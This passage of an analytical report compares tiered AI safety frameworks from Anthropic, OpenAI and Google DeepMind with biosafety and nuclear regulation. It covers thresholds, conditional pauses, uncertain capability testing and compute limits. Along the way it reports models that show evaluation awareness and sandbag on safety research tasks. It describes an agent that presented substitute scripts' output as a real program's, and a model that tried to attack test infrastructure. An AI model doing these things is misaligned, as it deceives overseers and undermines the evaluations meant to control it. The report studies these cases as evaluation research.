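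WHO had made a similar change in its 2020 laboratory manual. Anthropic's version resembles a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the assessment of misaligned models (those that might act against their developers' intentions) into eight claims, some with sub-claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that the company's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown and pervasive misalignment. A critic can challenge these claims one at a time, which isn't possible with a checklist, but the company doesn't put a number on "somewhat likely" in the claim itself.

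A British nuclear operator also has to convince a regulator, which can withhold permission, that its safety argument is adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and which in an earlier form advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy, reviewed part of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low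 but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's, and says that third parties with authority over every relevant developer would probably be the best judges.

### A threshold that would not hold still

The placement of the thresholds remained unsettled after the lists of controls were dropped. The most important threshold concerns models that automate AI research, because a company whose models improve their successors could quickly face all the other dangers. This threshold also defines a "highly capable" model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling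 researchers' productivity. In April the company said it meant progress.

The difference is large. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress combines three times as much computation with algorithms that are three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain. Two years' worth is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Now suppose AI tools double the pace of algorithmic gains alone, from 3× to 9× a year. The total is

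3 × 9 = 27,

which is only a year and a half of ordinary progress, since 9^1.5 = 27. The model has transformed half of the research effort and is still below the line.

In July Anthropic rewrote the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly have caused, with further acceleration likely. This second test is not met if AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it enough to keep total progress level, because Anthropic reasons that the steady trend would probably continue. The same model could therefore meet the test in a year when chips are plentiful and fail it in a year when they are scarce.

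The company also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 set it at significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams, with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has covered models that can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. The new threshold is more specific about the skill involved and stricter because it requires less damage, so the revisions have not all gone in one direction.

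### The pause becomes conditional

The rewrite of February 2026 also changed the promise to pause. In Anthropic's account, if one careful company stops while others press on with weak precautions, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 commits it to act in three situations:

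- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
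- A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy for about the same cost or less. It will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

If three rivals have highly capable models and only two can show that theirs are safe, the list doesn't require Anthropic to wait until its own model is safe, because it has no lead and not every competitor is careful. Yet a reckless rival is the case that prompted the change. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in situations outside the list.

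The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2025, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous if it was unsure of the model's abilities. The new rules do not require it to delay when it is unsure about its competitors, and it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to be sure. The 2023 policy also had an exception for reckless actors, but it was meant for emergencies, and pausing was the default.

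Anthropic may now take other companies' models into account in a way that the 2023 footnote did not allow. If the danger from the whole industry is high, it may justify going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add little to that danger. It must then analyse its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Other companies' models still do not raise the threshold for a dangerous ability, since the threshold for new weapons compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

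A university cannot justify growing Ebola virus at BSL-2 by saying that a rival does, and it doesn't need to, because the rival must follow the same federal rules. Anthropic's competitors don't have to follow Anthropic's policy, and this is the company's strongest argument for the change. It supports regulation at least as much as it supports a weaker promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that would limit its speed. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

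The conditions may already matter. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, at second hand, that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the filing for its stock market flotation from saying it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development to saying it "has met" it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says that co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei pledged on the first day of trading to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary". He made no exception for competitors, but this was a remark at an opening bell, and the July policy contains no commitment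 that is as unconditional.

### Lost precision or false precision?

Critics see a company that made a firm promise when it was easy to keep and weakened it as keeping it became harder. When version 3.0 appeared, Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he liked the emphasis on open reporting of risk. But he worried that if there were no thresholds to act as tripwires, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A rule that a company must stop at a given threshold also helps staff who want to stop, because they can point to it. Without one, they have to win the argument about whether the risk is acceptable each time, often against colleagues with a product to launch.

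Defenders reply that the thresholds were never as clear as they seemed. Anthropic's testers could not say with confidence whether some models had crossed one, and a detailed list of safeguards for a model nobody has built is largely guesswork. Defenders therefore consider it more honest to give a written argument that openly states its weak points than to assign a level number.

The defenders are right about the tests and the lists, and Anthropic's own record of unmeasurable buffers supports them. But the difficulty of measuring levels doesn't explain why Anthropic tied its pause to its competitors. It did so because it thought that pausing alone would do no good, which is a claim about how rivals would behave. Knowing whether a competitor "will soon develop" such a model is, if anything, harder than testing one's own.

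### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two of Anthropic's main competitors also use tiers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It also requires them during the development of a Critical model, which could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The original 2023 framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they did not affect its decisions.

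OpenAI's levels describe a model's abilities, as risk groups describe microbes, whereas Anthropic's ASLs after 2024 describe safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI measures some abilities against a fixed past baseline. Its High level in biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise as other AI improves. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the competitor.

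Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, defines critical capability levels separately for each danger instead of using one set of levels for all of them. The dangers include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Each level is a point at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. For each one, the company recommends how securely to protect the model weights, using RAND's scale. Its highest recommendations are for models that could automate AI research.

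DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level. A test result at this threshold suggests that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing, and it prompts a response plan so that DeepMind has time to prepare. The threshold serves the same purpose as Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, but it does not rely on one fixed multiple being right for every kind of danger. DeepMind also says that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

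## Assigning a tier when an AI model's capability is uncertain

An AI model's capability can't be measured as reliably as a piece of plutonium, which an inspector can weigh repeatedly with nearly the same result and a small, known error. Testers give the model a set of tasks and count its successes, and the count depends on the tasks, the testers' skill and the software around the model. The count may be far too low without any sign that something went wrong. Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all had to assign tiers to models whose test results were ambiguous.

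### Why a test score is a poor measurement

Testers try to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for an assistant that browses the web and runs code, OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests, gave the model supporting software and tried different prompts. OpenAI still calls the results a lower bound, because more training, longer runs or better software might bring out more capability.

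A score can fall for reasons that have little to do with ability. While SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was testing the agent on two sets of laboratory questions, the agent's behaviour apparently changed. It began to answer after one step of about 15 seconds instead of searching, reasoning and running code at length, and it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. In another task, the agent could not install or run a protein-design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. That failure is weak evidence about what the agent could do for someone who installed the program first.

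Tools can also raise a model's score. On ten biology questions that require a wide search of the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can add tools and train it further, long after the developer has finished testing.

Some scores are too high because a model that can browse may find the answers online, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI published a score of 43% for o3 on a test about faulty laboratory protocols, then reported a lower one after removing more ways to find the answers. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability only if the model did the work itself.

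Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Section 2*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model had saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic relied partly on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low. METR has a similar problem with its time horizons, which estimate the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours. In June it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust, so a regulator who had set a tier boundary in hours would have had to choose among them.

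Weighing plutonium does not change its mass, but testing an AI model can change its behavior, because models sometimes notice that a task is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that notices may behave better than it would in real use, or perform worse. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists among the limits of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' covert abilities stronger, than it believes.

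Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Gemini 4 Argon* reports much higher evaluation awareness in Google's latest frontier model, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. The post quotes reasoning in which the model decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That is good behaviour, but poor evidence of what the model would do if it did not expect researchers to read about it. A month later, Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model can hold back on purpose, extra effort with prompts and tools may not reveal its full capability.

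Further training may work better. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then found that training on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the ability without it. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to hide the ability, and if a model learned to hide one in some other way, it might be harder to recover. Testers also need good demonstrations, which are easy to collect for mathematics but hard to collect for making a new pathogen.

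### From answering questions to working in a laboratory

Most biological tests of AI models measure how well they answer questions, but a threshold about weapons concerns what people could do with the answers. Hong and colleagues tested that link directly in a trial published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic material. About half, chosen at random, could use language models from that period, and the rest had only the internet.

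Four of the 77 people with the models completed the whole workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

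Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioTIER* that the high failure rate in both groups reduced the trial's power to detect a difference. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 6 in favour of the models. The trial could easily have missed a near doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 12%.

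So the trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on novices in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one. It does not cover people with laboratory training, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared. Marshall and colleagues describe such studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. A company that has to assign a model to a tier before release will rarely have such a study to rely on.

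### Ruling in, ruling out and neither

Testers rule a capability in when they show that the model has it. They rule it out when they have good reason to think the model lacks it, even when a user tries hard to elicit it. Often they can do neither, and they report that they failed to rule it out. This may just as well mean that the tests were too crude to tell, though it is easy to misread as a mild report of danger.

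The most convincing way to rule out a dangerous ability is to find an essential step that the model cannot help with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), from an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends looking for such steps in weapon-making, which might include getting the materials, fixing failed protocols and releasing the weapon. A model that fails badly at one essential step is unlikely to carry a novice through the whole process. But a model that helps with each step separately might still be of little use to someone who has to do them all in order, with live material, and notice when one has gone wrong.

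The Forum does not expect any single test to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and says it is unclear which combination of evidence would. The question is hard partly because every member's threshold refers to uplift that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what these words mean.

Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The study measured the effect fairly precisely for research of this kind, but it could not show whether a factor of two and a half on a written plan is "significant".

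Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic and OpenAI use fixed past baselines, while Amazon and Meta compare a model with the research and tools available now. As public tools improve, the same model could fall below Amazon's threshold but stay above Anthropic's. The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question, because a moving baseline can hide a growing danger and a fixed one may become outdated.

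### What a negative result is worth

As with CDC's anthrax plates, a negative result is only as convincing as the test is sensitive. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind has a dangerous ability, and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 70 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, and it clears the other 30 and 810. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

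30 / (30 + 810) ≈ 3.6%.

If weak testing catches only 30% of the dangerous models, it clears 70 of them, and the chance becomes

70 / (70 + 810) ≈ 8%.

Before any test the chance was 10%, so a negative result from weak testing has told the developer very little. In general, if *p* is the chance beforehand, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, the chance after a negative result is

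*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

A positive result from the better test is also inconclusive, because 70 of the 160 models it flags, or 44%, are dangerous. A company whose model is flagged can therefore accurately say that it "cannot rule out" the ability.

The starting chance matters as much as the test. If the previous model was already close to the threshold, 50% may be a better guess than 10%, and then the same good test leaves

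0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

after a negative result.

A second test can help. If two tests each catch 70% of models that have the capability, and their mistakes are independent, two negative results lower the chance that a model has it from 10% to about 1.2%. But if both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models detect that they are being tested, the chance stays near 3.6%, the same as after one negative result. Similarly, two safety controls at a nuclear fuel plant can look independent but share a power supply.

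Nobody knows *s* for a real test of weapons-related ability. To measure it, testers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous.

### When the higher tier is worth its cost

The comparison behind lowering a biosafety level, expected damage against the cost of precautions, works for a model too. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the average loss that the higher tier's safeguards would avoid if it does, and *C* the extra cost of those safeguards. The higher tier is justified when

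*p* × *L* > *C*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose, again for illustration, that a disaster would cost $200 billion and that the extra safeguards would lower its probability by one percentage point if the model is dangerous. Then *L* is $2 billion. If the safeguards cost $50 million, the higher tier is justified whenever *p* exceeds 2.5%. Either of the negative results above would still leave *p* above that threshold, so the model should go up a tier even though it passed.

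If the safeguards would instead lower the probability of the disaster by only one in 1,000, *L* falls to $200 million and *p* has to exceed 25% to justify the higher tier. Chances of 3.6% and 8% are both far below that threshold, so only a positive result would be enough. Better testing changed *p* by a factor of about two, while a guess about how often criminals would succeed changed *L* by a factor of ten, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

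In practice, none of the three quantities is well known. *C* is the easiest to estimate, but it includes the legitimate work that safeguards prevent, such as answering a virologist's question that a filter blocks. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They add that someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. The rule doesn't settle those choices, but it can show what a person who refuses the higher tier must believe about *L*, which is useful in an argument.

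A company can remove safeguards later if a model turns out to be harmless, but it cannot recall weights that someone has copied. This favours provisionally placing a model whose capability is uncertain in the higher tier, as with a microbe that has no risk group yet.

Narrower safeguards would lower *C*, so a higher tier would be worth imposing at a lower *p*. Marshall and colleagues wrote 542 test prompts to separate dangerous biological information from the rest. They want AI models to refuse 249 of the prompts for general users because the answers might help cause a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research that is useful but open to misuse, which verified scientists should be able to discuss. The models should always answer the other 144. A higher tier could block only what belongs in the first two groups.

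### Models placed higher as a precaution

The companies have not published calculations like these. Their explanations do show how they treated doubtful results:

| Model | Threshold in question | Finding | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons to people with basic technical training | Not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence | High safeguards |
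| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Google's critical level for weapons | Judged below it, but at the alert threshold | Precautionary safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Not ruled out | Stricter controls, some work paused |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The same | Ruled in | Release with restricted cyber abilities |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Judged below it | Expanded biological safeguards anyway |

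When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had ruled out the need for anything above ASL-3 protection but had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 itself. Under its policy, that doubt was enough to call for ASL-3. *System card*, a catalogue entry on the model's test report, lists the evidence, which included the acquisition trial, sessions with expert testers, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders.

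The company also gave a practical reason for using the safeguards early, which was to test and refine them before it definitely needed them. The cost rule would subtract this benefit from *C*. The company said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Users would notice no difference on the day of release, but the company makes a different claim about the evidence in each case, and this changes what would justify removing the safeguards. If Anthropic had shown that the model was dangerous, it would need to show that it had been wrong, whereas for a provisional classification it only has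 to complete the tests.

OpenAI's evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. On virology troubleshooting, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all the models beat the average human score of 40%. On a test of practical know-how, it outscored most experts with doctorates but fell short of the experts' consensus answers. Specialists from a contractor, Signature Science, found that it gave no significant help with designing new threats beyond what existing resources provide. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version and saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found that it got some details wrong in ways that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

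OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and treated it as High anyway. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp", and it argued that small improvements can add up to a crossing even if each looks minor. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as a model for other developers. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.)

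Both companies' decisions look right given what they knew in mid-2025, because any plausible burden from a filter is small next to a loss of that size. The Hong trial, which ran that same summer, found no significant benefit to novices, which could suggest that both companies were too cautious. But the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and its results came too late to help either company.

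Both provisional classifications have lasted. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High the following month, again by its own account without definitive evidence, and has given GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 the same rating. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Keeping a provisional classification this long would be a fault for a microbe, as it was with the interim rules for SARS-CoV-2, because the virus did not become more dangerous in the meantime. AI models, however, have become more capable, so a case that was uncertain in 2025 may have become clear by 2026.

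### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's level for the most dangerous cyber abilities, Critical, took less than a month to settle. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development.

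While Astra's capability was still uncertain, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including in training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given.

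Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

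This is an example of ruling in a capability. Contamination cannot explain the result, because the flaws were new and had no published answers. The assignment still required some inference, because the expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" systems. This gap matters little here, since an error would only have placed the model too high.

An AI model's capability is easier to prove in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can run an exploit on an isolated machine and see whether it works. The equivalent test in biology would involve novices trying to make a real weapon. No one can run that experiment, so biological ratings rest on test questions, expert opinion and harmless substitutes, and they may stay provisional for as long as the thresholds exist.

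OpenAI was less able to prove that Astra is safe to release. It set traps in simulated tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that it behaves well or that it spotted the traps. The company expected the higher tier's safeguards to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems.

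### Judging a model by its predecessor

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can stand in for scarce specialists. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified that model from CB-2. The argument is that these weaknesses are bottlenecks, which is reasonable if they are real and no user can work around them.

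Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards that it had applied to other recent models. Under its policy, it plans similar safeguards for models that do cross CB-2, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. The rating therefore affects customers less than it affects the case Anthropic has to make for a model's safety. For models above CB-2, the policy recommends a stronger case, including an argument that well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards.

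Comparison with an earlier model is safest when the new one is weaker. In July, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already rated very low. The argument gets worse when each model is slightly better than the last. Five successive gains of 10% make a total of

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61,

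or 61%, although no single comparison shows more than a modest difference. OpenAI used this reasoning to move ChatGPT agent up. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses guards against the problem to some extent, since a model either still has a given weakness or has lost it.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but admitted that this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its May rewording of the CB-2 threshold had taken effect only two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification (*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). It is hard to tell whether Mythos 5 would have met the old threshold, which required less help from the model but greater damage. But a model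 this close to the threshold can change tier when the wording changes, even without new tests.

More recent models have been no easier to place in a tier. According to Mowshowitz, Google cannot rule out, in its summary for Gemini 4 Argon, that the model meets various thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, a level that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached, and that it shows more evaluation awareness. This awareness does not undermine ratings based on successes, because a model cannot fake a working exploit, but it weakens findings that a model falls short of a threshold, which keep it in a lower tier.

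## Does the comparison hold? The argument and its premises

AI companies already sort their models into tiers, even when tests don't clearly show which tier a model belongs in. A government that wanted to license models could copy from biosafety or nuclear regulation, but how much it should copy depends on how similar the hazards are. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, Hatz (2025) notes that nuclear comparisons dominate proposals about catastrophic risk from AI. Anthropic's levels are the best-known example of AI tiers that borrow from biosafety.

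The case for borrowing rests on six premises:

1. People can identify the hazard before it reaches anyone.
2. A stable measure tracks how dangerous it is.
3. It stays in a place that people can seal off.
4. Each tier has controls that people know to work.
5. Someone other than the operator can check the classification.
6. People can correct a mistake in time.

If all six premises were true of AI models, a regulator could sort the models into tiers much as it sorts microbes or plutonium. But none of the six is perfectly true even of microbes, so a critic has to show an exception for AI that is worse than those biosafety committees and nuclear inspectors already tolerate.

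### Identifying the hazard first

Nuclear material comes closest to meeting the first premise. American law has named the same three materials since the 1950s, and an unexpected fourth is unlikely. Biosafety regulators do face surprises, such as SARS-CoV-2 and the Australian mousepox virus. NIH assesses a new microbe by starting from the microbe's nearest known relative, so a tiered regime can work despite some ignorance about what it regulates.

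It is also less clear what kind of harm to look for from AI. Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, observes that pathogens attack only the bodies of their hosts, which change little and which medicine has studied intensively. AI could also do damage through computer systems, infrastructure, markets or politics. A scientist with a new virus knows which questions to ask: whether it infects human cells, how it spreads and how often it kills. A forum post, *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, suggests that a model's ability to copy itself might be the counterpart of infectivity. That would cover a model that spreads by itself, but not one that stays on its server and gives useful advice to someone planning a poisoning.

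Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compare AI development to crossing a minefield. You have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones you can't detect yet. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but speak only for themselves. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that most attempted the first task, some the second and almost none the third. Anthropic's policy of early 2025, for example, acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but left it out of the policy's commitments because the company didn't yet understand that danger well enough.

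Lists of dangers can grow. Google DeepMind's framework covered three kinds of misuse in February 2025 and had added harmful manipulation by September. But adding to a list doesn't help with the first model that has a dangerous ability nobody has listed.

A threshold on computing power might cover dangers that no one has identified. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for thresholds on training computation over tests of dangerous abilities, because tests can't find a failure that nobody has thought of, and a very large training run calls for caution whatever the tests show. NIH similarly does not treat a microbe as harmless because it is unlisted. A computation threshold can serve this purpose only if danger rises with computation.

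### Computing power as a counterpart to grams

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares uranium enrichment with AI development in detail. Uranium ore is processed into yellowcake and then enriched uranium, while raw materials are made into chips, which are used to train a model. Both processes are long and expensive, both yield something with peaceful and harmful uses, and a regulator can quantify the quality of the input to each. The match is inexact because chips do the processing rather than being processed, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) illustrates this similarity with a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside a nuclear power station, neither of which is easy to hide.

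Computation is also countable. Sastry and colleagues credit Nvidia's H100 chip with 990 trillion operations a second and assume that it achieves 30% of that in practice. In a year of 31.5 million seconds, one chip performs

990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 31.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.4 × 10²¹ operations.

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 1,070 chips running for a year, or 10,000 chips running for about 39 days. An auditor who knew how many chips a company had and when it used them could roughly check how much computation it had done.

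Two kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, but the same amount of computation produces a better model every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train last year can be matched this year with about 0.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, so a limit set at ten times the largest existing run would be reached in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more middling models while missing capable ones that were trained efficiently.

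The compute threshold also ignores part of the computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computation spent on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, a later stage, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that all of them count training computation but none imposes duties on inference, the running of a finished model. A nuclear inspector would face the same problem if customers could enrich fuel further after taking it away.

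Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends them as an easy way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers can estimate a model's computation before the model exists and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. It also warns that computation predicts risk poorly, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model, and would use the threshold only as an easy first filter for deciding whom to examine. That is a sensible use, but it abandons the analogy with nuclear material, where the quantity in grams determines a site's category.

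Biosafety offers a better defence of tiers because its levels do not depend on a numerical threshold. Committees weigh several properties of a microbe to judge which level it needs, and the system has worked tolerably for decades. Tiers can do without a stable measure if the people who assign them are competent and independent. Nuclear thresholds can also become outdated; the 20% enrichment line, for example, made more sense when high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) was scarce. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute rules at least once a year, and mention as a possible model the US list of select agents, which officials must review every two years.

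### Keeping it in one place

A thief who takes plutonium leaves less behind, so the next inventory comes up short. Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, and an inventory would find nothing missing. Microbes fall somewhere in between, because one vial can seed any number of others. Laboratories control who can enter the room and open the freezer, but they don't count the microbes.

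Biological containment also has gaps. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a "grey zone" of hobbyists, newcomers and under-resourced laboratories that handle dangerous material outside the standard protocols without intending harm. It warns that AI may enlarge this group.

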